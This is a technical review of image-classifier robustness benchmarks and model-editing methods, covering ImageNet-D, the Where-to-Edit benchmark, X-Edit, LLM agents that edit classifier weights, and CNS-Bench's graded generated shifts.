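The ImageNet-D researchers built test sets from the shared failures of one to eight surrogate models and measured the accuracy of three other models on them: CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Accuracy fell as they added surrogates, but more slowly after the fourth, so they settled on four. They report the same pattern for backgrounds, textures and materials.

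The result shows that the surrogates' failures on the selected images weren't just chance. If models failed independently of one another, a new model would do as well on the selected images as on the rest of the pool, but it clearly does worse. The experiment can't separate difficult images from wrong labels, because both would lower every model's accuracy. The three test models are also a poor choice for showing that failures transfer widely, because one is a CLIP model trained on the same data as the surrogates and another has a surrogate as its encoder. The low scores of the ImageNet-trained ViTs are better evidence of wide transfer.

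Guo's relabelled photographs allow a cleaner test. Of the 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, 444 have labels that both relabellings confirm and show no other class. A group of 36 models not used in the selection averaged 44% accuracy on these 444, compared with 22% on all 5,735. Wrong and ambiguous labels evidently explain much of the low score, but some of the photographs are correctly labelled and still hard for other models.

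Sivakumar and colleagues also found that models share weaknesses on generated images. They used each of six surrogate models, including convolutional networks, transformers and a CLIP model, to select the hardest of several variants of an image. In 569 cases, all six selected variants with a hot-air balloon. Three other models were 11.9 points less accurate on those variants than on other variants of the same image. The labelled object was the same across variants, so its difficulty can't explain the drop. However, balloon is itself an ImageNet class, so a model that predicted "balloon" may have correctly identified something in the picture.

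Selecting failures is a reasonable way to find images worth studying if people check the labels, but using the resulting set to rank models or estimate how often they fail causes problems. The same is true of sets that keep images on which two models disagree. *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for multimodal models, also keeps images and prompts on which three surrogate models all fail, and people then check them. It reports the surrogates' accuracy before and after selection, so readers can at least see how much of the difficulty the selection created.

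### Attempts to improve the scores

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of data augmentation on a ResNet-50. All four had earlier reduced errors on ImageNet-C, a test with noise, blur and similar corruptions. One was AugMix, which Richards and colleagues had also tried. The other three were SIN, which trains on images with repainted textures; ANT, which adds noise designed to confuse the network; and DeepAugment, which distorts images with other neural networks.

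| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.82% | 81.74 | 10.22% |
| SIN | 63.42% | 78.45 | 8.81% |
| AugMix | 66.88% | 74.70 | 8.75% |
| ANT | 65.95% | 76.74 | 10.09% |
| DeepAugment | 66.54% | 70.31 | 9.37% |

None of them helped on ImageNet-D. Robustness to blur and noise apparently doesn't carry over to these images, much as training against corruptions had brought only small gains on BREEDS. The standard ResNet-50 in the table got 10.22%, even though an ordinary ResNet-50 was one of the surrogates and should score zero. The two must have had different weights, or the researchers scored them differently.

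Pretraining helped more. A ConvNeXt pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k did better on all three parts of the test than one trained only on ImageNet-1k, especially on backgrounds. Switching from a ViT to a Swin or ConvNeXt architecture improved the background score but slightly lowered the other two.

By far the largest gain came from training on generated images. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for ten more passes, adding either 111,098 ImageNet photographs or the same number of generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. The two sets had the same number of images per class.

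| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.4% |
| Generated images | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-D more than tripled, although the network had trained only on generated images that the surrogates classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that varied generated images can make models more robust. The ObjectNet result supports them only modestly. Training on generated images beat training on extra photographs by 17.5 points on ImageNet-D, but by only 1.3 points on ObjectNet's real photographs. Most of the improvement therefore seems specific to images from this generator and these prompts. A developer who trained on such images could greatly raise an ImageNet-D score with little benefit in practice.

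### Results from 2025 and 2026

*AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D* (Sahota, 2025) tested Apple's AIMv2, which learns by predicting both image patches and text. A large AIMv2 model scored 41.92% when choosing among ImageNet-D's own class names. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.07% in the same test, close to the 21.61% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for it. This is further evidence that they also gave CLIP this shorter list of names.

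AIMv2's score is nearly twice that of any CLIP model in the 2024 study, but the comparison favours AIMv2 because it is larger than CLIP ViT-B/32 and no AIMv2 model was used to select the images. CLIP ViT-L/14 is similar in size and would be the natural comparison, but it was a surrogate in that selection, so it can only score zero.

In November 2026, Sivakumar and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 19.69% on ImageNet-D, restricted to the benchmark's own classes. Their models included ConvNeXt, DINOv2, EVA-02 and SigLIP, and most were newer than the models Zhang and colleagues tested. The images therefore remain difficult for models that were not used to select them. However, these models are encoders and classifiers of moderate size, mostly released by 2024, and the average does not show how their results differ. Neither study tested the large multimodal models of 2026.

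## A set of vision transformer errors and attempts to repair them: the Where-to-Edit benchmark

The Where-to-Edit benchmark is a set of 4,306 images that one ViT-B/16 misclassifies. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test model editing, which means correcting a given error in a trained model without changing its other behavior. A little over half of the images are photographs, and the rest are generated or rendered. A second, stronger ViT classified the photographs correctly, whereas ImageNet-D contains only images that all four of its surrogate models got wrong.

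### Finding errors through disagreement

The photographs come from a maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition, in which two classifiers label a large collection of unlabelled photographs and people check only the ones where the two answers differ most. If a photograph shows a single object and the classifiers give different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

The next photograph to check is

x = arg max of d(f(x), f′(x)) over all photographs x not yet chosen

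where f(x) and f′(x) are the classes predicted by the two models and d is the distance between those classes in WordNet. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, who introduced the method, measured d along the shortest path between the two classes. Each link in the path counts half as much as a link one level higher in the hierarchy. A drake and an American coot, both water birds, are 0.0037 apart, while a fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart, or 23 times as far. The competition therefore favours photographs where one model's answer would look absurd to the other.

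Wang and colleagues used it to compare eleven ImageNet classifiers on 168,000 photographs from Flickr. For each pair of classifiers, they took the 30 photographs with the largest distances among those on which both models were at least 80% confident. Five graduate students then judged whether each photograph contained the first model's answer and whether it contained the second's. Exactly one model was right on 53.5% of the photographs, both were right on 32.9%, and neither was right on 13.6%.

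Yang and colleagues paired the ViT-B/16 they wanted to repair, the base model, with a stronger model of the same design, trained first on image-caption pairs, as CLIP is, and then on ImageNet. They searched Flickr using keywords related to the ImageNet classes. For each photograph selected by the competition between the two models, two of the researchers checked the label predicted by the stronger model. Checking a predicted label is much quicker than choosing one from 1,000 classes.

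### Sixteen kinds of mistake

The result is 2,354 photographs in 16 groups. The photographs in each group have the same label, and the base model gives them all the same wrong answer. The last column lists the likely kind of error for each group, based on the class names.

| Label | Base model's answer | Photographs | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | Half track | 410 | Look-alike |
| Dumbbell | Barbell | 240 | Look-alike |
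| Go-kart | Racer | 172 | Look-alike |
| Water tower | Beacon | 159 | Look-alike |
| Ambulance | Minibus | 155 | Look-alike |
| Unicycle | Mountain bike | 149 | Look-alike |
| Viaduct | Pier | 129 | Look-alike |
| Volleyball | Basketball | 123 | Look-alike |
| Candle | Matchstick | 113 | Look-alike |
| Manhole cover | Doormat | 80 | Look-alike |
| Fountain | Lakeside | 155 | Scene instead of object |
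| Racket | Volleyball | 137 | Scene instead of object |
| Balloon | Toyshop | 75 | Scene instead of object |
| Banana | Grocery store | 75 | Scene instead of object |
| Umbrella | Restaurant | 49 | Scene instead of object |
| Cheeseburger | Plate | 133 | Both may be right |

Pairs of similar-looking objects account for 73% of the photographs. Some are closely related, such as dumbbells and barbells, while others share little more than an outline, such as water towers and beacons. The racket group is hard to categorize, but the presence of a sports court could explain why the model predicts "volleyball" when the labelled object is a racket.

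Some of the benchmark's "errors" may be correct answers that differ from the label, because a photograph can show more than one thing. A photograph of a cheeseburger on a plate also shows a plate, and Vendrow and colleagues found that the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, so training encouraged the base model to answer "plate". The scene groups have a similar problem, since a photograph of bananas on sale may well show a grocery store. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, both models were right on 38% of the photographs that at least one got right. Their annotators checked both models' answers, but Yang and colleagues describe checking only the label suggested by the stronger model. Repairing an "error" of this kind teaches the model to prefer one object in the picture over another, which may be useful but doesn't make it better at recognising either.

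### What the competition misses

A photograph to which both models give the same wrong label has a distance of zero, so the competition will never select it. Such photographs can be common. Wang and colleagues tested two of their classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, and both gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of 7,500, or 42%. The two ViTs that Yang and colleagues used have the same architecture and were both trained on ImageNet, so they probably share many errors too.

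If the models give different wrong answers, the competition can select the photograph, but the checkers should reject the stronger model's suggested label. The search therefore finds only errors that the stronger model doesn't make. Wrong labels are less likely to remain than with ImageNet-D's selection, because each label must be suggested by one model and accepted by the human checkers.

Confusions between closely related classes also get a low priority. Two terrier breeds are close together in WordNet, so mistaking one for the other ranks below almost any confusion between an animal and an object. This may be why the 16 groups contain no animals.

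The groups cover only 16 of the 999,000 possible combinations of a correct and an incorrect class. The smallest group has 49 photographs, so the researchers presumably left out rarer confusions, but they don't explain in the paper how they chose these 16.

### Oil paintings and stage lights

The other 1,952 images test two changes that are rare in ImageNet photographs.

| Group | Images | Classes | Examples of classes | Source |
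|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil painting | 860 | 22 | Stingray, bullfrog, envelope, syringe | The Stable Diffusion method behind ImageNet* |
| Stage light | 1,092 | 32 | Vase, piano, jellyfish, pay phone | PUG |

Yang and colleagues describe both sources as text-to-image generators, with the label as part of the prompt. This is true of the oil paintings, but PUG's images are rendered without a prompt, so the two groups can have different faults. An oil painting may not show the labelled class. The stage-light images, which presumably come from the lighting part of PUG: ImageNet, always contain the intended object, but it may be too dark to recognise. Two of the researchers checked the labels of both groups, which helps, though people who already know the label may find an object that others would miss.

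To test repairs on a smaller model, ViT-S/16, the researchers removed the images that it classified correctly, which left 65% of the photographs and all of the artificial images. Although the smaller model is weaker than the base model, it correctly classified about 820 photographs that the base model got wrong, so many of these errors are specific to one trained network.

The 100% figure is surprising because even similar networks usually disagree on a few of nearly 2,000 images. The images may be extremely hard for any ordinary ViT, or many of the objects may be unrecognisable. The paper reports no scores from humans or a stronger model that could distinguish between these explanations.

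### Why group sizes are not error rates

The base model scores 0% on every group by construction, so its score doesn't show how often an error occurs. The number of photographs in a group doesn't show this either, because Yang and colleagues don't report how many photographs of each class they searched. If the 410 jeeps mistaken for half tracks came from 5,000 jeep photographs, the error rate would be at least 8%, but if they came from 100,000, it could be as low as 0.4%.

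The group sizes also depend on how many photographs Flickr returned for a keyword and how far apart the two classes are in WordNet. Wang and colleagues likewise note that the MAD competition in general compares models with each other and gives no absolute measure of performance. The benchmark does provide a list of confusions that occur in real photographs, with dozens of examples of each. These examples can be used to test whether a repair also fixes other cases of the same error, as it should.

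### Choosing which weights to change

Yang and colleagues start from one misclassified image and its correct label. The simplest repair is to fine-tune the whole network on that image until it classifies the image correctly, but adjusting all 86 million weights of a base ViT can easily change its predictions for other images.

The researchers therefore looked for a small part of the network to adjust. Using 100 photographs of volleyballs mistaken for basketballs, they fine-tuned either the attention parts or the feedforward parts of three neighbouring layers at a time. Fine-tuning the feedforward parts of layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between fixing similar errors and preserving other answers. Changing the attention parts disturbed other answers more.

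The three feedforward parts contain about a sixth of the network's weights, and a second network, called a hypernetwork, selects which of these weights may change for each image. Each feedforward part of a base ViT has two weight matrices, joined by 3,072 intermediate units. For each unit, the hypernetwork makes one decision about the unit's weights in the first matrix and another about those in the second, for a total of 3,072 × 2 × 3 = 18,432 decisions across the three layers.

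Training the hypernetwork on real errors would require a large collection of them. Yang and colleagues instead create artificial disturbances with CutMix, a method that pastes a piece of one picture onto another:

1. Take an ImageNet photograph x′ and record the class probabilities that the ViT gives it.
2. Paste a patch from an unrelated picture onto it to make a new image x. The patch covers between 5% and 33% of the picture and tends to change the probabilities.
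3. Have the hypernetwork choose weights for x, and fine-tune only those for five steps, so that the probabilities for x move back towards those for x′.
4. Adjust the hypernetwork so that its choices work better and include fewer weights.

The hypernetwork learns to minimise

KL(p(y | x′) ‖ p_edited(y | x)) + λ × (number of weights chosen)

The first term measures how far the edited model's probabilities for the patched picture are from the original ones. The second term favours small edits, and λ sets how strongly. The method replaces yes-or-no choices with values between 0 and 1 so that they can be trained. Training took about nine hours on one graphics card and needed no examples of the errors to be repaired.

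When a real error comes up, the hypernetwork scores each group of weights and selects those with scores above a threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning then changes only these weights, stopping when the model confidently gives the correct label or after 100 steps. Raising the threshold reduces the share of the ViT's weights that can change, which ranged from 12.4% down to 0.83% in the experiments.

A pasted patch imitates a distracting object or background reasonably well, but it looks nothing like an oil painting or coloured light. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a hypernetwork trained on images with pasted patches works on real errors. They also tried making small changes to the photographs, computed to fool the ViT, which takes more computation than CutMix and worked about as well.

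### Success, generalization and locality

Every test begins with the original model and makes one edit. Three measures describe the results:

- Success rate is the share of edits after which the model classifies the edited image correctly.
- Generalization rate is the share of other images in the same group that the model then classifies correctly.
- Locality rate is the share of unrelated images for which the model's answer stays the same.

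For a group S containing n images, the generalization rate is

GR(S) = (number of pairs in which an edit on one image corrects the other) / (n(n − 1))

Each pair counts twice, once in each direction, because an edit on the first image may correct the second but not the reverse.

Suppose a group has three misclassified photographs, A, B and C, and the researchers also check ten unrelated images.

| Edit made on | Edited image correct? | Other images in the group corrected | Unrelated answers unchanged |
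|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| B | Yes | 2 of 2 | 7 of 10 |
| C | Yes | 0 of 2 | 10 of 10 |

The success rate is 100%, the generalization rate is 3/6 = 50%, and the locality rate is 26/30 = 87%. The edit on B corrects the most errors but also does the most damage.

Most ImageNet photographs are so easy that an edit would rarely change the model's answer, so Yang and colleagues chose 2,071 unrelated images on which the base model was close to undecided. The images came from ImageNet and two related sets, one of sketches and one of artistic renditions. A locality rate of 80% on these images therefore doesn't mean that an edit would change 20% of the model's answers in ordinary use.

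The test is also poor at detecting an edit's most likely side effect. If an edit teaches the model to label an image "volleyball" instead of "basketball", the model may start labeling real basketballs as volleyballs. The locality set covers 1,000 classes with only about two images per class on average, so an edit that ruined the recognition of basketballs and changed nothing else would typically lower the locality rate by about 0.1 percentage points. A generalization rate measured on volleyballs alone would not reveal the problem either, because a model that labeled every image "volleyball" would score 100%. A fairer test would include correctly classified photographs of both classes in each group.

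Generalization also means something different for the artificial images. Every photograph in a natural group needs the same correction, but the oil paintings belong to 22 classes. If the classes are about equally common, roughly 95% of pairs of oil paintings combine two different classes, as do about 97% of pairs of stage-light images. An edit on a painted stingray therefore mostly has to improve the model's predictions for paintings of other classes, such as envelopes and bullfrogs. These two groups test whether a single example can teach the model about a style or a kind of light, which is far more ambitious than teaching it one correction.

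### How the editing methods compare

Most methods had a success rate close to 100%, so correcting a single image is easy, but achieving high generalization and high locality together is difficult. The table summarises the results for ViT-B/16, which the paper mostly gives as curves. Several of the methods were originally developed for language models.

| Method | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
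| LoRA | Small extra matrices in the attention parts | Good locality, poor generalization |
| T-Patcher | One added unit in the last feedforward part | Generalization varies greatly between images |
| ROME | Half of the last feedforward part, by solving an equation | Transfers poorly from language models to ViTs |
| KE and MEND | The last three feedforward parts, with changes written by a hypernetwork | Poor locality on photographs, poor generalization on artificial images |
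| KN and SPT | Weights chosen by their effect on the loss | A trade-off between generalization and locality, worse than the new method's |
| Yang and colleagues' method | Weights in layers 8 to 10 chosen by a hypernetwork | The best trade-off of those tested |

No setting of the new method was best on both locality and generalization. When the hypernetwork selected fewer weights to edit, locality improved and generalization fell. At a given level of locality, though, the new method corrected more of the similar errors than the other methods did. Unlike T-Patcher and ROME, it also needs no earlier training data during the edit. Results for ViT-S/16 were similar.

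The comparison somewhat favours the new method. The researchers chose to edit layers 8 to 10 after experimenting on volleyball photographs, which are also one of the 16 test groups, while KE, MEND, ROME and T-Patcher edited the network's last layers. Plain fine-tuning also edited layers 8 to 10, so comparing the new method with it better shows what the hypernetwork contributes.

When the researchers selected weights at random instead of using the hypernetwork, the results were similar to those of fine-tuning with a penalty that discourages changes to many weights. The hypernetwork's choices became much better than random ones only when fewer than 1.65% of the ViT's weights could change. For larger edits, much of the benefit seems to come from limiting how many weights change, regardless of which ones they are.

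Results also improved when the method used two or three images from the same group, averaging the hypernetwork's scores for them before choosing the weights. This is encouraging because a developer who has noticed a recurring error usually has more than one example of it. With hundreds of examples, ordinary fine-tuning can also work well, as Gao and colleagues showed with the failures found by AdaVision's users.

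### Do errors in a group have the same cause?

Yang and colleagues compared which weights the hypernetwork selected for different images. They measured overlap as the number of weights selected for both images divided by the number selected for at least one. Two random selections of 5% of the weights would overlap by about 2.6%. The overlap was substantial between images in the same group and much lower between images from different groups. The researchers conclude that the hypernetwork finds the weights needed to correct a specific error.

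The overlap alone is weak evidence that a confusion such as volleyball and basketball has a location in the network, though that would be an important result. The hypernetwork's input is the ViT's representation of the image, without the correct label. Photographs of the same object with the same wrong answer will usually have similar representations, so a hypernetwork will tend to choose similar weights for them, whatever caused the errors. Volleyball photographs that the ViT classifies correctly would be a useful control. If the hypernetwork chose the same weights for them, its choice would have more to do with pictures of volleyballs than with the error.

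The advantage over randomly chosen weights shows that the selection matters for small edits, but random selection is a weak baseline. A stronger test would be to edit the weights chosen for one image to repair the error on another. If weights chosen for one volleyball photograph repaired the error on a second as well as the second's own weights did, and weights chosen for a jeep photograph did not, that would support the idea that the volleyball errors share a cause.

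### Attention heads and feedforward layers

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) later reached a different conclusion about which part of a ViT to repair. In *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, they found that the attention parts influence a ViT's predictions more than the feedforward parts do. Long-Kai Huang had also worked on Where-to-Edit. Each layer's attention has several heads, which combine information from the image patches in different ways. The new method identifies the heads most responsible for a wrong answer and removes the features they contribute. It then learns a projection, a fixed adjustment to the image's vector, to limit changes to other answers. They report better generalization and locality than earlier ViT editors achieved.

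The two findings are compatible because a part of the network can strongly influence the answer and still be a poor place for fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues retrained attention weights, which can change what a head does for every image, whereas Huang and colleagues removed selected features.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows how to trace a ViT's prediction to internal features, including spurious ones such as graffiti for the class "freight car". In tests on seven ImageNet classes known for spurious correlations, switching off such features made the model rely on them less, with little loss of overall accuracy.

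But finding a part of a model that responds to the wrong thing doesn't guarantee a repair. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined all 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 for chest X-rays and found one that focused on annotations, or markings added to the image. Erasing the annotations from the affected images partly restored attention to the medically relevant areas. In a separate test, switching off the head made no significant difference to the classifications (p = 0.34), and neither did switching off all three heads of this kind (p = 0.53). These tests can't rule out a small effect, but they suggest that the same information can reach the classifier by other routes.

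### A retest on medical images

*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Yang and colleagues' method on ViTs that classify medical images. The errors to repair came from a validation set, and accuracy was measured on a separate test set. The table shows the number of errors repaired and the change in test accuracy in percentage points. The fine-tuning in this comparison includes a penalty on large weights.

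| Images | Yang and colleagues' method | Fine-tuning | X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 12 of 14, −3.3 | 14 of 14, −0.9 | 14 of 14, −0.4 |
| Skin | 77 of 93, −28.4 | 93 of 93, −4.0 | 92 of 93, −1.0 |
| Organs | 3 of 3, +0.1 | 3 of 3, 0.0 | 3 of 3, +0.2 |
| Retina | 27 of 38, −9.3 | 38 of 38, −3.5 | 38 of 38, −0.5 |
| Liver fibrosis, first task | 6 of 11, −33.3 | 11 of 11, −29.8 | 11 of 11, −5.7 |
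| Liver fibrosis, second task | 1 of 8, 0.0 | 8 of 8, −56.7 | 8 of 8, −4.3 |

On the skin images, the method designed to limit side effects did seven times as much damage as fine-tuning and repaired fewer errors. In all, it repaired 126 of 167 errors, compared with 166 for X-Edit. This is much worse than the original results would suggest.

The two studies tested the method differently, however. Yang and colleagues made one edit at a time, starting from the original model, and left the repair of many errors together to future work. Small damage from each edit may add up over 93 corrections. Some of the medical test sets are also small. The liver set has 141 images, so each image accounts for 0.7 percentage points. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who had to train a new hypernetwork for each dataset. The results are a strong reason not to use the method for repeated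 corrections without further testing, but they are weaker evidence about single edits.

X-Edit takes a more direct approach to protecting other answers. It first finds the layers that matter for an error by adding noise to the image's internal representation, restoring one layer's feedforward output at a time, and measuring how much the probability of the correct label recovers. It then changes the weights W of those layers under the condition

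(W + ΔW P) K₀ = W K₀

where K₀ contains the layer's inputs for 500 images that the model already classifies correctly, ΔW is the desired change, and the matrix P removes any part of the change that would affect those inputs. The layer's output for these inputs therefore stays the same. In practice the method also allows changes along directions that these images hardly use, so the protection is very close to exact rather than perfect.

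Liu and colleagues call this a mathematical guarantee, but it covers the 500 stored examples and not new patients. Accuracy on the test set still fell by up to 5.7 points. A rare subpopulation absent from the 500 images would have no direct protection, and added errors on it could lower average accuracy too little to be noticed.

### Editing whole classes

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, criticise methods that correct errors image by image. One of their examples is a bus in snow that a classifier calls a snowplow, much like the minivans in the PromptAttack experiments. They propose changing the model's treatment of a whole class, using the difference between the class's average vector before and after fine-tuning:

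κ_c = (mean vector of class c after fine-tuning) − (mean vector before)

Adding or subtracting such vectors can move images from one class towards another. In a test on satellite images, this made a model stop recognising a chosen class entirely, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 99.5%.

Forgetting a class is simpler than repairing a subpopulation, because the change should affect every image of the class. An edit for buses in snow should change the answer for some buses but not others. One version of the method applies the change only to images whose vectors are close enough to the class average. Images of a rare subpopulation may lie far from that average, which could be why the model misclassifies them, so this version might not apply the edit to them.

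### Language models that edit classifiers

By late 2026, general-purpose language models could make such repairs themselves. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) gave five language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tools to inspect and change a classifier's weights. To repair an error, the language model received eight examples with the desired labels and 64 others whose predictions should stay the same. It saw only how the classifier responded to the images, not the images themselves. It could test the classifier 20 times and make eight changes, but it could not use gradients to train it.

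The score is the share of target images changed as intended minus the share of other images on which the edit had a side effect. For example, an edit that fixed 85% of the errors and spoiled 5% of the correct answers would score 0.80. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16, first with standard training and then with a method called Edit-Ready Training.

| Task | Standard: Astra | Standard: Opus | Edit-ready: Astra | Edit-ready: Opus |
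|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct misclassified sketches | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Correct a confusion between two classes | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Move a type of object to another class | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Move a bird species to the other Waterbirds class | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The sketches are the closest match to a subpopulation repair, and both agents did well on them without special preparation. Edit-Ready Training practices small edits during the classifier's training. At each step, it makes a temporary change to the last layer, measures whether the change works on new images without disturbing others, and adjusts the whole network to make such changes easier. This helped most where standard networks were hard to edit. On a ResNet-50 trained for Entity-30, one of the BREEDS tasks, it raised Astra's score for repairing a confusion from 0.46 to 0.79. Small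 differences between scores mean little because each score comes from only about eight edit requests.

The agents could change any weight, but Astra edited the last layer in 291 of 292 attempts and Opus in 296 of 308. This fits the evidence from last-layer retraining that the earlier layers often already contain the necessary information. Where-to-Edit instead changes layers 8 to 10 and leaves the last layer unchanged. Nobody has tested the agents on the Where-to-Edit images, so the two approaches can't be ranked.

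Side effects remain a problem for the agents too. After the final edit, accuracy on the full test sets was 3 to 4 points lower than before, however the network had been trained. This may not be worth it for a rare subpopulation, because if its errors make up 1% of all images, correcting all of them raises accuracy by only one point.

Agents can also look for faults that nobody has described to them. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave vision models faults that can occur when developers move them to a new system, such as reversed colour channels or weights stored in the wrong order. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 123 of 162 damaged models and left all 21 undamaged ones alone. Nine of the twelve faults it overlooked were in ViT-B/16, which stores no record of its normal internal activity for comparison. When the researchers supplied such a record, the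 agent repaired 8 of 12 damaged ViTs instead of 4 and overlooked no faults.

Unlike subpopulation errors, these faults come from changes to good weights, so a correct repair exists and the agent only has to undo the damage. A ViT that mistakes a jeep for a half track has no earlier, correct state to return to.

### Storing corrections outside the model

Errors can also be corrected without changing a model's weights. *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. It splits a person's explanation of the right answer into short factual statements and stores each with a link to the relevant part of the image. When a new question and image are similar enough to a stored case, it adds the matching statements to the prompt. In tests on four models, these corrections carried over to related questions and images better than those of earlier editing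 methods.

The method does not change the model's weights, so a correction can affect only the questions for which it is retrieved. This protects unrelated answers, but a correction can help with a new image only if the method recognises that the image belongs with a stored one. The method also requires a model that can use written explanations, which an ordinary ViT classifier cannot do.

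## Generated shifts of increasing strength: CNS-Bench

CNS-Bench is a set of 192,168 generated images in which a shift, such as snow or a cartoon style, gets stronger in steps. In ImageNet* and ImageNet-D, a shift is either present or absent. Dünkel and colleagues object that this can't distinguish a classifier that fails in any snow from one that fails only when snow covers most of the object. That difference would matter to a company building self-driving cars. A similar argument had already been made for ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur come in several grades. One classifier can have lower average accuracy than another and still get worse more gradually as the shift gets stronger.

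Dünkel and colleagues describe earlier tests made with text-to-image models as binary, but graded shifts from generative models were not entirely new. *Control+Shift* also generates datasets with shifts of varying intensity.

### Making the snow heavier

The images come from Stable Diffusion 2.0. To start close to ImageNet, the researchers described each class with a word learned by Textual Inversion. For each combination of class and shift, they then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that they add to the generator's own:

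θ* = θ + s × θ_LoRA

Here θ stands for the generator's original weights and s is the strength of the shift. At s = 0 the generator draws an ordinary school bus, and raising s adds more and more snow. The training objective for the adapter is

p*(X | c) ∝ p(X | c) × p(X | c₊)^η

where X is an image, c is the class ("school bus"), c₊ is the class with the shift ("school bus in heavy snow"), and η is a fixed weight. With the adapter on, the prompt "school bus" therefore favours images that would also suit the longer prompt.

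Because each class has its own adapter, snow can look different on a bus and on a husky. But an adapter can also learn other things that tend to appear with snow in pictures of that class, so the shift isn't perfectly isolated.

A diffusion model sets an image's layout in its early steps and adds texture and detail later. If the adapter that adds snow were active from the start, it could turn a bus seen from the front into one seen from the side, and an error caused by the new angle could be mistaken for an effect of snow. The researchers therefore keep the adapter off for the first 25 of the 100 steps. The bus then mostly keeps its position and outline as the snow increases.

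CNS-Bench also tested a simpler method, which gradually moves the prompt's vector towards that of the longer prompt. It worked for some classes, but for others it changed the layout, produced unrealistic images or failed to strengthen the shift consistently.

CNS-Bench covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight shifts are styles, such as cartoons, paintings and tattoos, and the other six are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms. Each starting image gives a series of six images, one without the shift and five with it at strengths from 0.5 to 2.5.

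### The failure point

The failure point is the lowest strength at which a classifier f gets an image wrong:

s_fail = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

where X(s) is the picture at strength s and c is its correct class. If a classifier recognises a bus at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1.0 but calls it a snowplow at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5. The true value could lie anywhere between 1.0 and 1.5, because the benchmark only has pictures at intervals of 0.5.

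Counting the failure points at each shift strength across many images shows whether a model fails gradually or suddenly. Suppose two models both recognise 100 buses without snow, and neither recognises a bus again after failing on it.

| Strength of snow | New failures, model A | New failures, model B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 96% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 92% | 100% |
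| 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 2.0 | 4 | 8 | 84% | 90% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 20 | 80% | 70% |

Model B has the better average over the five strengths, 91.6% against 88.0%, and would also score higher in a binary test with light snow. In a binary test with the heaviest snow, model A would score 10 points higher. The better choice depends on how much snow the user expects.

### Filtering out-of-class images

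A strong adapter can distort the object until it no longer belongs to its class. In a check of 2,966 series with snow or a cartoon style, the share of images that clearly showed the class fell from 98% at strength 1.0 to 92% at 1.5, 84% at 2.0 and 71% at 2.5. If the rest were not filtered out, a classifier's accuracy would fall as strength increased, even if the shift did not affect its ability to recognise the object.

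To get these figures, they automatically accepted pictures that DINOv2 and at least one of three ImageNet classifiers recognised and that CLIP scored as a close enough match to the class name. Two people then labelled each of the remaining 2,700 or so pictures as "class", "partly class" or "not class". A single "not class" label made a picture out-of-class.

The usual filter relies on CLIP's similarity between the picture and the text "A picture of a school bus". The new one combines four similarities:

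- CLIP's similarity between the picture and the class name
- CLIP's similarity between the picture and the class name with the shift
- the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and for its unshifted version
- the same comparison using DINOv2's vectors

CNS-Bench discards a picture if at least two of the four scores are too low. The last two help because they compare the bus in snow with the same bus without snow, so they don't depend on how well CLIP has learned the class name.

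| Filter | Out-of-class images removed | Valid images removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text similarity only | 90% | 36% |
| Four-part filter | 88% | 12% |

To see how this affects the measured drop in accuracy, suppose a classifier recognises 90% of unshifted images. At the highest strength there are 800 valid images, of which it recognises 560 (70%), and 200 out-of-class images, all of which count as errors. The true drop is 20 points. Filters tend to discard difficult images, so suppose the classifier fails on half of the valid images that each filter removes.

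| Images used | Correct / total | Accuracy | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images only | 560 / 800 | 70.0% | 20.0 points |
| No filter | 560 / 1,000 | 56.0% | 34.0 points |
| CLIP text similarity only | 416 / 532 | 78.2% | 11.8 points |
| Four-part filter | 512 / 728 | 70.3% | 19.7 points |

A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. Its accuracy was much too low without a filter, but with the four-part filter, its accuracy drop was close to the drop on hand-labelled images. However, the researchers seem to have set the filter's thresholds on those same labelled images, which covered only two of the 14 shifts.

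In a separate check of the finished benchmark, people judged only three of 300 randomly chosen images to be out-of-class (1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 3%). The sample covered all strengths, so the rate could be higher at strength 2.5.

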